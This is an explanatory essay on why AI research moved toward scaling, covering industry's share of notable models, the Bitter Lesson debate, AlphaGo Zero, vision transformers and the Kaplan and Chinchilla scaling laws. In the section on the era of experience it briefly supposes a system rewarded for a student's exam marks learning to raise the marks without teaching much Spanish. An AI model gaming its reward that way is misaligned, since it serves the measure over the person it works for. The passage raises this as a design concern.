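| Industry's share of the ten biggest AI models (three-year average) | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
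| How often industry, alone or with universities, held the best score across 20 benchmarks | 62% before 2017 | 91% since 2020 |
| Share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to industry | 21% in 2004 | almost 70% in 2020 |

Industry still builds almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 released in 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from a university alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of them. But the definition of "notable" raises industry's share somewhat. The list comes from Epoch AI, and Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* gives its criteria. A model can qualify by improving on the state of the art or attracting many citations, but also just by costing more than a million dollars to train, which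 few universities can afford.

Other measures have moved back towards universities. Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in companies, universities or government, the share going to companies fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Companies hired about as many in 2024 (288) as in 2022 (280), while the number going to universities rose from 79 to 145. Universities also wrote 68.1% of AI papers in 2024, compared with 11.5% for industry.

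Citation counts are harder to interpret. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as other papers. Yet industry's contribution to each year's 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. It seems more likely that companies now publish less about their best work than that they have lost influence over research. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

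Companies had two reasons to fund scaling in particular. The first was that its results were more predictable. A principal scientist at Apple, whom Koch and Peterson interviewed anonymously, called more data and computation the path of least resistance. The improvement from adding them might shrink, but a company can count on getting some, whereas it can't predict an intellectual breakthrough. The second was that Google and Facebook already had enormous stores of data and the computers to process them, which gave them an advantage in any competition that depended on both.

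The timing suggests that money followed results, at least at first. AlexNet came from a university group in 2012. Google had started its deep learning lab the year before, but Facebook didn't open one until 2013, and Microsoft didn't start putting billions into AI start-ups until 2019. After that, results attracted money and money bought further results, so industry's share of large models doesn't show which drove the other. The cause would be clearer if companies had funded several approaches equally and scaling had still come out ahead.

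### Citations and camps

Researchers also belong to groups, which tend to favour their own members. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who pioneered expert systems, recalled that outsiders saw ARPA's funding as highly political and thought that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were "in". *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) tells the history of AI as a long conflict between this symbolic camp and the neural network researchers, or "connectionists", whom it had mocked and ostracised.

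To trace the conflict, they built two collections of publications from the Web of Science database. A search for terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network" gave 106,278 connectionist publications, and a search for terms such as "expert system", "logic programming" and "theorem prover" gave 65,522 symbolic ones. They then counted the publications cited in each collection, period by period, and used the ratio of the two counts to measure which camp had more academic influence.

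They also mapped the 100 most-cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". The map links two authors if other people often cite them together. An algorithm that finds tightly connected groups divided the map into two clusters.

The clusters are good evidence that the two literatures were separate, but weak evidence of hostility. People cite the work they use, and someone training a network has little use for a paper on theorem proving, even one by a friend. Another problem with the ratio is that neither list of search terms includes hidden Markov models, which outperformed rule-based systems in speech recognition, or support vector machines, which separate two categories by the widest possible margin and were for years the main competitors of neural networks. The connectionist share could therefore rise even while both camps shrank relative to statistical methods.

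Institutions do seem to have mattered to the camps themselves. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that in 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, a venue dedicated to deep learning. The conference came just after AlexNet's success, so it can't have caused it, but it may have sped up what followed.

### Methods that came back

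If methods spread only because of their results, neglected methods should usually stay weak even with proper support. But if institutions matter a lot, some should turn out to be excellent. Neural networks before 2012 are the best-known case, and both sides can cite them as evidence.

The basic design was sound in 1989, but the field spent much of the next two decades on other things. A field that was wrong about neural networks for that long could be just as wrong about something else today. Still, the neglect was fairly reasonable. Neural networks were slow and awkward to train on 1990s computers, and training wasn't guaranteed to find the best solution, while support vector machines performed well and came with mathematical guarantees. ImageNet also didn't exist yet. When the results arrived, researchers switched within about a year despite the stigma, which suggests they weren't motivated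 mainly by loyalty to a camp.

So the field seems to have switched because of results, which became possible only when the chips and datasets were available. Hidden Markov models followed the same pattern. They had existed since the 1960s but needed more data and faster computers before they could beat other methods. Both examples come from a biased sample, though, because it leaves out good methods that never got the chance to succeed.

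Comparing fields with different standards also helps separate the explanations. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning across the sciences, finds that deep learning is centred in computer science, while medicine has kept logistic regression, an older method that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an outcome. The study links this difference to how the two fields validate their findings, which supports the institutional explanation. But medical datasets are often small, and a doctor may need to know which factor matters, so the older method may simply suit the work. Since 2015, deep learning has also grown faster than overall scientific output in all four of the broad domains studied, including the health and social sciences, so the habits of computer scientists are unlikely to explain all of its growth.

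The most direct test would be to give several methods the same computing budget, the same data and equally skilled people, with chips and software suited to each method, and compare how fast they improve. At the scale of today's leading models that would be very expensive, and the companies that could afford it have little reason to pay for it. In 2012 a student could change a field's opinion with chips made for video games. A neglected method now has to compete with systems that have had years of tuning and enormous budgets, so the lack of a successful rival is weaker evidence for scaling than it would have been then.

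## What does the bitter lesson claim, and where does it break down?

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the field changed course mainly because computation kept getting cheaper. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argued that methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. People who want to train ever larger language models often cite the essay in their support, though Sutton isn't sure that it supports them.

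### The argument

The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed. The obvious way to improve a program is then to build in their own knowledge of the task. This is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains level off. Writing down knowledge takes time away from methods that scale, researchers become attached to their approach, and the added knowledge complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Meanwhile, computation gets much cheaper, and other researchers overtake them using search or learning. The lesson is bitter because the researchers who were overtaken wanted programs that work the way they believed their own minds work.

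*The Bitter Lesson* claims that general methods using more computation overtook methods built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. It predicts that this will keep happening, because search and learning can use as much computation as anyone supplies. It advises researchers to stop building in ideas about things like space, objects and symmetry, and to build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself. A reader can accept the history and doubt the forecast and the advice. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Sutton called the lesson an empirical observation about a 70-year period that doesn't have to apply to the next 70 years.

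An example with invented numbers shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose a method with built-in knowledge has an error rate of 0.20 + 0.30 × C^(−0.3), where C is the amount of compute, and a general method has an error rate of C^(−0.2).

| Compute (C) | Error with built-in knowledge | Error of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

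The general method gets everything wrong at first and is still well behind with a hundred times as much compute. The curves cross at about C = 1,400. Reaching that point takes nearly 16 years if compute per dollar doubles every 18 months and the budget stays the same, or about five years if compute grows 4.4-fold a year, as the compute used to train AI models has since 2010.

This result depends almost entirely on the 0.20, the error that no amount of compute removes because the built-in knowledge is partly wrong or incomplete. If we lower it to 0.05, the crossing moves to about C = 2.2 million, about 32 years away at the slower rate. If we lower it to zero, the general method never catches up. Sutton's conclusion therefore requires both cheaper compute and a limit on how well methods with built-in human knowledge can perform, and that limit has to be fairly low if the crossing is to come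 soon.

### Go without human games

The best real example of such a crossing is from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its developers had trained one network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. A second network estimated who was winning, and a search program used both networks to look ahead.

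The next year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) described AlphaGo Zero, which used the rules of Go but no human games. Its single network starts with random parameters. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to guide 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The moves the search selects are usually much better than those the network initially rates highest, so training adjusts the network to match the search and to predict who won the game. The better network then improves the search, which provides better moves to learn from.

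After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score is a bit misleading as a test of Sutton's claim, because the two programs also had different designs. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games to predict expert moves. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours, even though it was worse at predicting experts' moves.

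The human-trained network in that comparison only imitated people. AlphaGo Master combined human games and hand-made features with AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. Human knowledge didn't help in the end, but a program that used plenty of it still played far better than any person.

AlphaGo Zero also succeeded at Go without learning it the way people do. Ladders, which are long capturing sequences, are among the first things human beginners study, but the program mastered them only late in training.

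Go suits Sutton's argument well because the rules provide a perfect simulator and every game has a clear winner, so a program can use computation to generate new training data. Image recognition has no equivalent simulator or built-in way to score answers, so a program can't generate training data in the same way.

### Images with fewer assumptions

When Sutton wrote his essay, the best vision systems retained few human ideas. One was convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried doing without it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each image into square patches and fed these to an ordinary transformer as if they were words. A 224-by-224-pixel image, cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches, becomes a sequence of 196 patches. At the start of training, the network has no information about which patches are adjacent.

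With 1.3 million training images, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained both kinds on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million images. When trained on 9 million images, one transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation, but it did better when both were trained on 90 million or more. The same was true of a larger pair.

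When trained on the full collection, transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same performance. Adding a convolutional front end to a transformer helped a little on small compute budgets and made no difference on large ones. The largest transformer was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the best convolutional network trained on the same collection (88.55% against 87.54%), and took about a quarter of the computing time to train.

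This is good evidence for Sutton's view that built-in assumptions help early and matter less later. But the convolutional network lost its lead because there was more training data, and cheaper computation doesn't supply labelled photographs. A hospital with 10,000 scans of a rare disease can't get to 90 million by waiting for cheaper computation, so a convolutional network could remain the better choice there for as long as scans are scarce.

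### Brooks and the total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that deep learning still depends on human ingenuity, which has moved to designing the network, choosing how to train it, and collecting and labelling the data.

His first example was convolution. He thought that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. This turned out to be wrong, at least when 300 million training images were available. The trained vision transformers also learned the layout of the image, as shown by the similar codes they learned for patches in the same row or column.

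Brooks's point about data holds up better. He described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, he wrote, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The colour a camera records depends on much more than the colour of the object, and tens of millions of training images hadn't been enough for the network to learn to correct for this. Developers could collect and label many more images, but Brooks thinks that would build in knowledge just as much as programming the correction would.

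AlphaGo Zero also supports him on design, because people came up with two changes to its network that greatly improved its play. Silver and colleagues compared several network designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching from a plain convolutional network to a residual one, in which signals can skip over layers, added more than 600 points on the Elo scale used to rate players, and merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games.

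The best answer to Brooks is that designing a general network takes a different kind of knowledge from writing rules for one task. Nothing in a residual network is specific to Go, and the transformer went from translating sentences to recognising images with hardly any changes. People can reuse these designs for many tasks, whereas a rule about stop signs only helps with stop signs. Sutton argues along these lines in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast recorded in 2026, where he says that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. This answers Brooks's point about design, but not his point about labels, which contain a lot of human knowledge about a particular task.

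Brooks's other complaint was about energy and money. He wrote that the computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives some reason for optimism. An early AlphaGo ran on 176 graphics chips with a combined power rating of over 40,000 watts, while AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's specialised chips and used a small fraction of that. But these figures are for playing, not training, and Brooks also worried about who could afford to train such systems. That worry was justified, since companies now build almost all the notable models.

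He also noted that chips were improving more slowly. Sutton's argument relies on computation getting cheaper, but training compute has grown mostly because budgets have grown, and budgets can't keep multiplying for decades.

Sutton now wants AI to use far less energy. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. His co-founder Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more power than that. He thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

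### Nielsen and the meaning of "ultimately"

Sutton wrote that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, pointed out in rough notes on the essay that that word could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton's first example, Deep Blue, judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature applied to a rook stuck behind its own pawn. If the pawn might capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the normal value of an open file. This feature mattered a great deal in the second game against Kasparov.

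Twenty years after that match, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the strongest chess programs still used evaluation functions that experts had refined over decades. Their own program, AlphaZero, learned from self-play instead. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he's right, someone who took Sutton's advice about chess in 1997 could have spent the next twenty years losing to programs that relied on expert knowledge.

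Sutton reasonably replies that somebody has to develop general methods before the compute arrives. He told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a much earlier program that learned backgammon by reinforcement learning and beat the world's best players. If everyone had waited until self-play could win at chess or Go, there might have been much less to scale up. The advice makes sense for a field where some people can work on methods that don't yet beat the alternatives, but much less sense for an engineer who needs a product next year.

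Nielsen's examples from physics are harder to answer. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems, such as lattice field theory (simulating fundamental particles on a grid), are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but can be solved once researchers build the symmetries into the model. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees, and suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

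This seems right, and it fits the invented curves. Because an exact symmetry is true, building it in adds no permanent error, and the general method may never catch up. Sutton could reply that people often believe their knowledge is exact when it isn't, as some designers of early speech recognisers probably did, but that reply is weak when the knowledge is a well-tested symmetry of physics. He also lists symmetries in his essay among the things researchers should not build in.

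Nielsen also observed that nobody used deep learning to make operating systems or pocket calculators, and thought that routinely doing so was decades away, if it ever happened. That now looks too cautious for operating systems, since language models write a lot of ordinary software. But they still write conventional code, and a learned system that writes a calculator program should still use the exact procedure for addition.

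### Are language models an example?

Patel told Sutton that people use *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that it's an interesting question whether these models are a case of the lesson. They use massive computation, but they also put in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects them to reach the limits of that text and be outperformed by systems that learn from experience. By 2026 he was calling them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

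Sutton also argues that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what would happen if it did something. In his view, it has no real goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world. He adds that its parameters stay the same while people use it, so it can't learn from its mistakes. Patel answered that reinforcement learning does give these models goals, such as solving mathematics problems, and that they had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because you can work out the consequences of an axiom by computation, but you have to learn about the physical world by trying things.

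Patel's strongest point was that a language model might be a good place to start learning from experience, because it already gets some answers right. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because one side still wins a game of Go played that way, so there was something to learn from in the first game. Random text is almost never useful. If a question has a single correct answer of ten tokens, a program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will be right about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Reinforcement learning can't improve a program that never earns a reward. Training on human text first solves this problem.

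Sutton accepts that starting from human knowledge isn't wrong in principle, but says that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He suspects this is because people get locked into that approach, though he admits this is speculation. AlphaGo Zero's win over Master fits his view, but the recent history of language models fits it less well. Their developers started by imitating human text and were invested in that approach, but they still added reinforcement learning, which produced much of the improvement between GPT-4o and o3.

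The disagreement may also have narrowed. Speaking alongside Sutton in 2026, Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that his big disagreement is with not letting models learn afterwards. A network tends to lose what it learned before if you update all of it on one new example at a time, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new units with random weights. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these algorithms rather than apply them to an existing one.

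### The era of experience

Sutton made his positive proposal in April 2025, in a paper with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that most of the human data that could still improve a strong AI system has been used up or soon will be, and that the next large source of data will be the systems' own experience. They want systems that learn continuously over months or years and act through code, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. Such systems could plan and reason in ways that don't have to resemble human thought.

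Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured consequences. At present a person often rates a model's answer before anyone has tried the advice in it, so the model can't discover a better strategy if the rater doesn't recognise its value. If a user asked a health assistant to improve her fitness, a separate network in their scheme would turn this request into a reward calculated from her heart rate, sleep and steps. If she was unhappy with the results, her feedback would change how that network combined the measurements. Some safeguard of this kind is essential, because a system rewarded for a student's Spanish exam marks, for example, may learn to raise the marks without teaching much Spanish. It is far from clear whether occasional feedback would catch such problems in time.

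Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof therefore learned mostly from experience, but because it started with human proofs, it supports Patel's view about as well as theirs.

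Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". This now looks wrong as a description of pretraining as a whole, because figures OpenAI released in November 2026 show loss falling faster in its recent models. But the figures don't separate the gains due to human text from those due to better methods or other data, so they don't refute the claim about human data alone.

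A more basic difficulty is speed. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second for three days, but a health assistant has to wait a month to find out what a month of exercise does, however much computation it has. Go was such a good case for the bitter lesson because more computation produced more experience, and this isn't true of the real world. One solution is simulation. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital told Sutton and Javed that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulators. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting these simulators by hand. Sutton thinks that any simulator people write will be tiny compared with the real world, and wants systems to learn their own. He also told Patel that digital systems could share what they learn, so that each new one wouldn't have to start from scratch as a child does. Thousands of assistants with different users could collect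 a lot of experience in a month, but they still wouldn't see the effects of ten years of exercise any sooner.

Both men have now started companies. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Javed expects Oak Lab's approach to do worse than existing systems before it does better, and thinks the big AI companies are too committed to their products to accept that. Sutton's argument predicts poor early results for a general method that doesn't yet have enough compute, but a method that was never going to work would have much the same results in its first few years.

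## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

Researchers can partly check in advance whether more compute will improve a language model. They train many small models, measure how the loss falls as the models grow, and extend the trend to a larger model before building it. These loss forecasts are reliable enough that companies plan very expensive training runs around them. Forecasts of what the model will be able to do are much less reliable.

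### From small runs to a forecast

The basic formula is a power law, L = a × x^(−b), where L is the loss, x is the number of parameters, tokens or FLOP, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b × log x, so the measurements fall on a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. Suppose three small models trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP have losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.9, so researchers can predict a loss of about 2.92 for a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP before they train it.

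The line can't go on forever, because it would eventually reach a loss close to zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Later formulas therefore include a minimum loss above zero.

In *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, describes these laws as essentially about how to divide compute between model size and data. According to DeepTech深科技's summary of the review, *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), Weng traces the idea to theoretical work from 1992. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues found power laws experimentally in translation, image classification, language modelling and speech recognition. The exponent b depended mostly on the task, and changing the network's design mainly shifted the whole curve. A better design therefore lowered the loss but barely changed the rate at which it fell.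 There are several competing theories about why the curves have this shape.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fitted laws of this kind to transformers. Their most influential result was that, with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much data. For a thousandfold increase in compute, that comes to roughly 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens.

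### Gopher and Chinchilla

Developers largely followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as the smaller GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were much too large for the amount of data they were trained on. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed the results in three ways. In the easiest to picture, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more tokens so that the total compute stayed the same. Models that are too small can't make good use of all that data, and models that are too large see too little of it, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. They plotted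 this best size against the compute budget on logarithmic axes, fitted a line through the nine points, and extended it to Gopher's budget, which was almost 200 times the largest of the nine.

Another of their methods fitted a single formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, halving the second term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as many tokens.

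To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. The formula gives these losses for the two:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
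| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

In Gopher's predicted loss, the data term is almost five times the size term. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget makes little difference, since cutting its data to 1.2 trillion tokens to match Gopher's budget would add 0.007 to its predicted loss.

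The best split comes from minimising L while holding 6 × N × D fixed. At the minimum, a 1% increase in parameters has to reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens, since otherwise it would pay to move compute from one to the other. This gives the condition

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Gopher, the left side of the condition is about 0.018 and the right side is about 0.070, so adding data would have helped about four times as much as adding the same percentage of parameters. Solving the condition for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where C is compute. If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, so parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in Kaplan's law.

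Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, averaging 67.6% against 60.0% and scoring higher in 51 subjects. But the cost of training limited Hoffmann and colleagues to this one comparison at full scale, and Chinchilla also used a different training algorithm and tokenizer. In their smaller tests, the new algorithm improved performance by itself, so the higher ratio of data to parameters may not account for the whole gain.

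### Why Kaplan's law gave different advice

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and the model does best if the schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, planned for 130 billion tokens, for all their models. If you stop such a run early to see how well a model does on less data, the learning rate is still too high, and the loss is worse than it would be with a schedule matched to the shorter run.

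In a 2026 blog post, Diogo Almeida, formerly of OpenAI, called the original scaling law the result of a bug. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, he objected to the fixed token budget and the falling learning rate, which made training curves flatten as if the models had nothing more to learn. Sander Dieleman of DeepMind commented that the mistake had probably led the industry to waste a huge amount of compute on oversized, undertrained models.

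The evidence that the schedule was the main cause is fairly weak, though. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), which analyses more than 900 training runs, points out that Hoffmann and colleagues showed a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best split between parameters and data.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had used mostly small models and left embedding parameters out of their counts. These parameters make up the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. They are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's. Pearce and Song estimated that a model with N other parameters has about 47,491 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters.

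| Parameters without embeddings | Embedding parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 million |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 20.2 million |
| 70 billion | 0.2 billion | 70.2 billion |

From the first row to the second, the parameter count grows tenfold without embeddings but only 3.5-fold with them. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to rise much faster with compute than it does.

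To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes and counted parameters in Kaplan's way. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's kind of schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann's explanation implies it should have fallen. All five models had fewer than 5 million parameters, so the result for schedules may not hold at larger sizes.

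Tuning also seems to explain part of the gap. *Resolving Discrepancies* closes it partly by shortening the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises, and by adjusting the learning rate and batch size to suit the model's size. These changes cut the loss substantially in small runs but only marginally in large ones, so they alter the slope of the line. According to DeepTech深科技, Weng considers Kaplan's law a reasonable local approximation for small models that went wrong when people extended it to much larger ones. This seems fairer than calling it a bug, although the mistake was expensive.

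### Errors in the fit

The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. Its first two methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, but its fitted formula implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from one of the paper's charts to investigate the mismatch. They read each run's size and compute from its dot's position, and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 240 usable runs.

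The program that fitted the formula stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had set it to minimise the average error over the runs instead of the sum. Averaging shouldn't change the answer, but it made the numbers small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. The early stop also explains why the paper's margins of error were implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

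Rounding did further damage. The unrounded value of β was 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The refitted formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The refitted formula gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the predicted gap is about half as large as before. It also restores the ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. It predicts that a model with 46 billion parameters, trained on about 910 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute, which gives a rough idea of how much compute Gopher's ratio wasted. The individual constants remain uncertain. The estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, because a larger B and a larger β can nearly cancel out over the range of the data.

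DeepTech深科技 reports that Weng uses this case to warn that the precision of the data, the settings of the fitting program, the range of model sizes and the definition of a parameter can all change the exponents. Her review includes an interactive simulation in which readers can add a little noise or rounding and see how the forecast for a large model changes. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that many omit details needed to reproduce the fit. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024), which reports more than 1,000 fitted laws, finds that results also vary with the random seed (the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its data).

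A formula can also fit the runs it came from and still forecast badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in the Chinchilla data and used it to predict the higher-compute ones, up to a gap of 50 times. The formula fitted the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that the line they had treated as straight curved slightly, and that even smaller models might be best at large compute budgets.

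The advice to increase parameters and data at about the same rate has held up better than the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues note that several other groups reached the same conclusion, although one found that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

Developers now often deliberately ignore the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and a developer also has to pay to run the model. By the refitted formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, but processing each token for users would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users.

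### When the data runs out

Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the standard laws come from training in which data is plentiful and the model sees each token once. By Chinchilla's ratio, a model with one trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion needs about 200 trillion. Good text is limited, so developers have to consider training on the same text several times.

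DeepTech深科技's account of Weng's review covers a 2023 law by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which each extra pass through the data is worth a fixed proportion less than the one before, so repetition gradually stops helping but never does harm. If each pass were worth 80% of the previous one, endless repetition would be worth no more than five times the original data.

In practice it can, because the network may memorise its training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds an overfitting penalty to the formula. Strong weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling every parameter towards zero, cut this penalty by about 70%. Above a certain compute budget, further repetition did more harm than good, and it was better to use the compute on a larger model.

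Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, take this idea much further. The overfitting term in their law is

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes through them. The term is zero for a single pass. It grows with more repetition or a larger model and shrinks with more unique data. They found that loss keeps falling as compute increases, even on a fixed dataset, if developers use much more weight decay for larger models and average the predictions of several networks. With 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's ratio gives 250 billion parameters. For 10²⁹ FLOP of compute, their law recommends about 7,000 times as many, spread over several networks.

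That number deserves a lot of caution. They report that their rule for settings such as weight decay stayed close to the best choice at 16 times the compute used to fit it, which is a respectable test. But 10²⁹ FLOP is a thousand times the 10²⁶ mark that training runs first passed in 2025, and Kaplan's law also went wrong when extrapolated a long way. According to DeepTech深科技, Weng also notes that the laws for repeated data she reviewed are purely empirical, and that no theory yet explains why repeated text loses value as it does.

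### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

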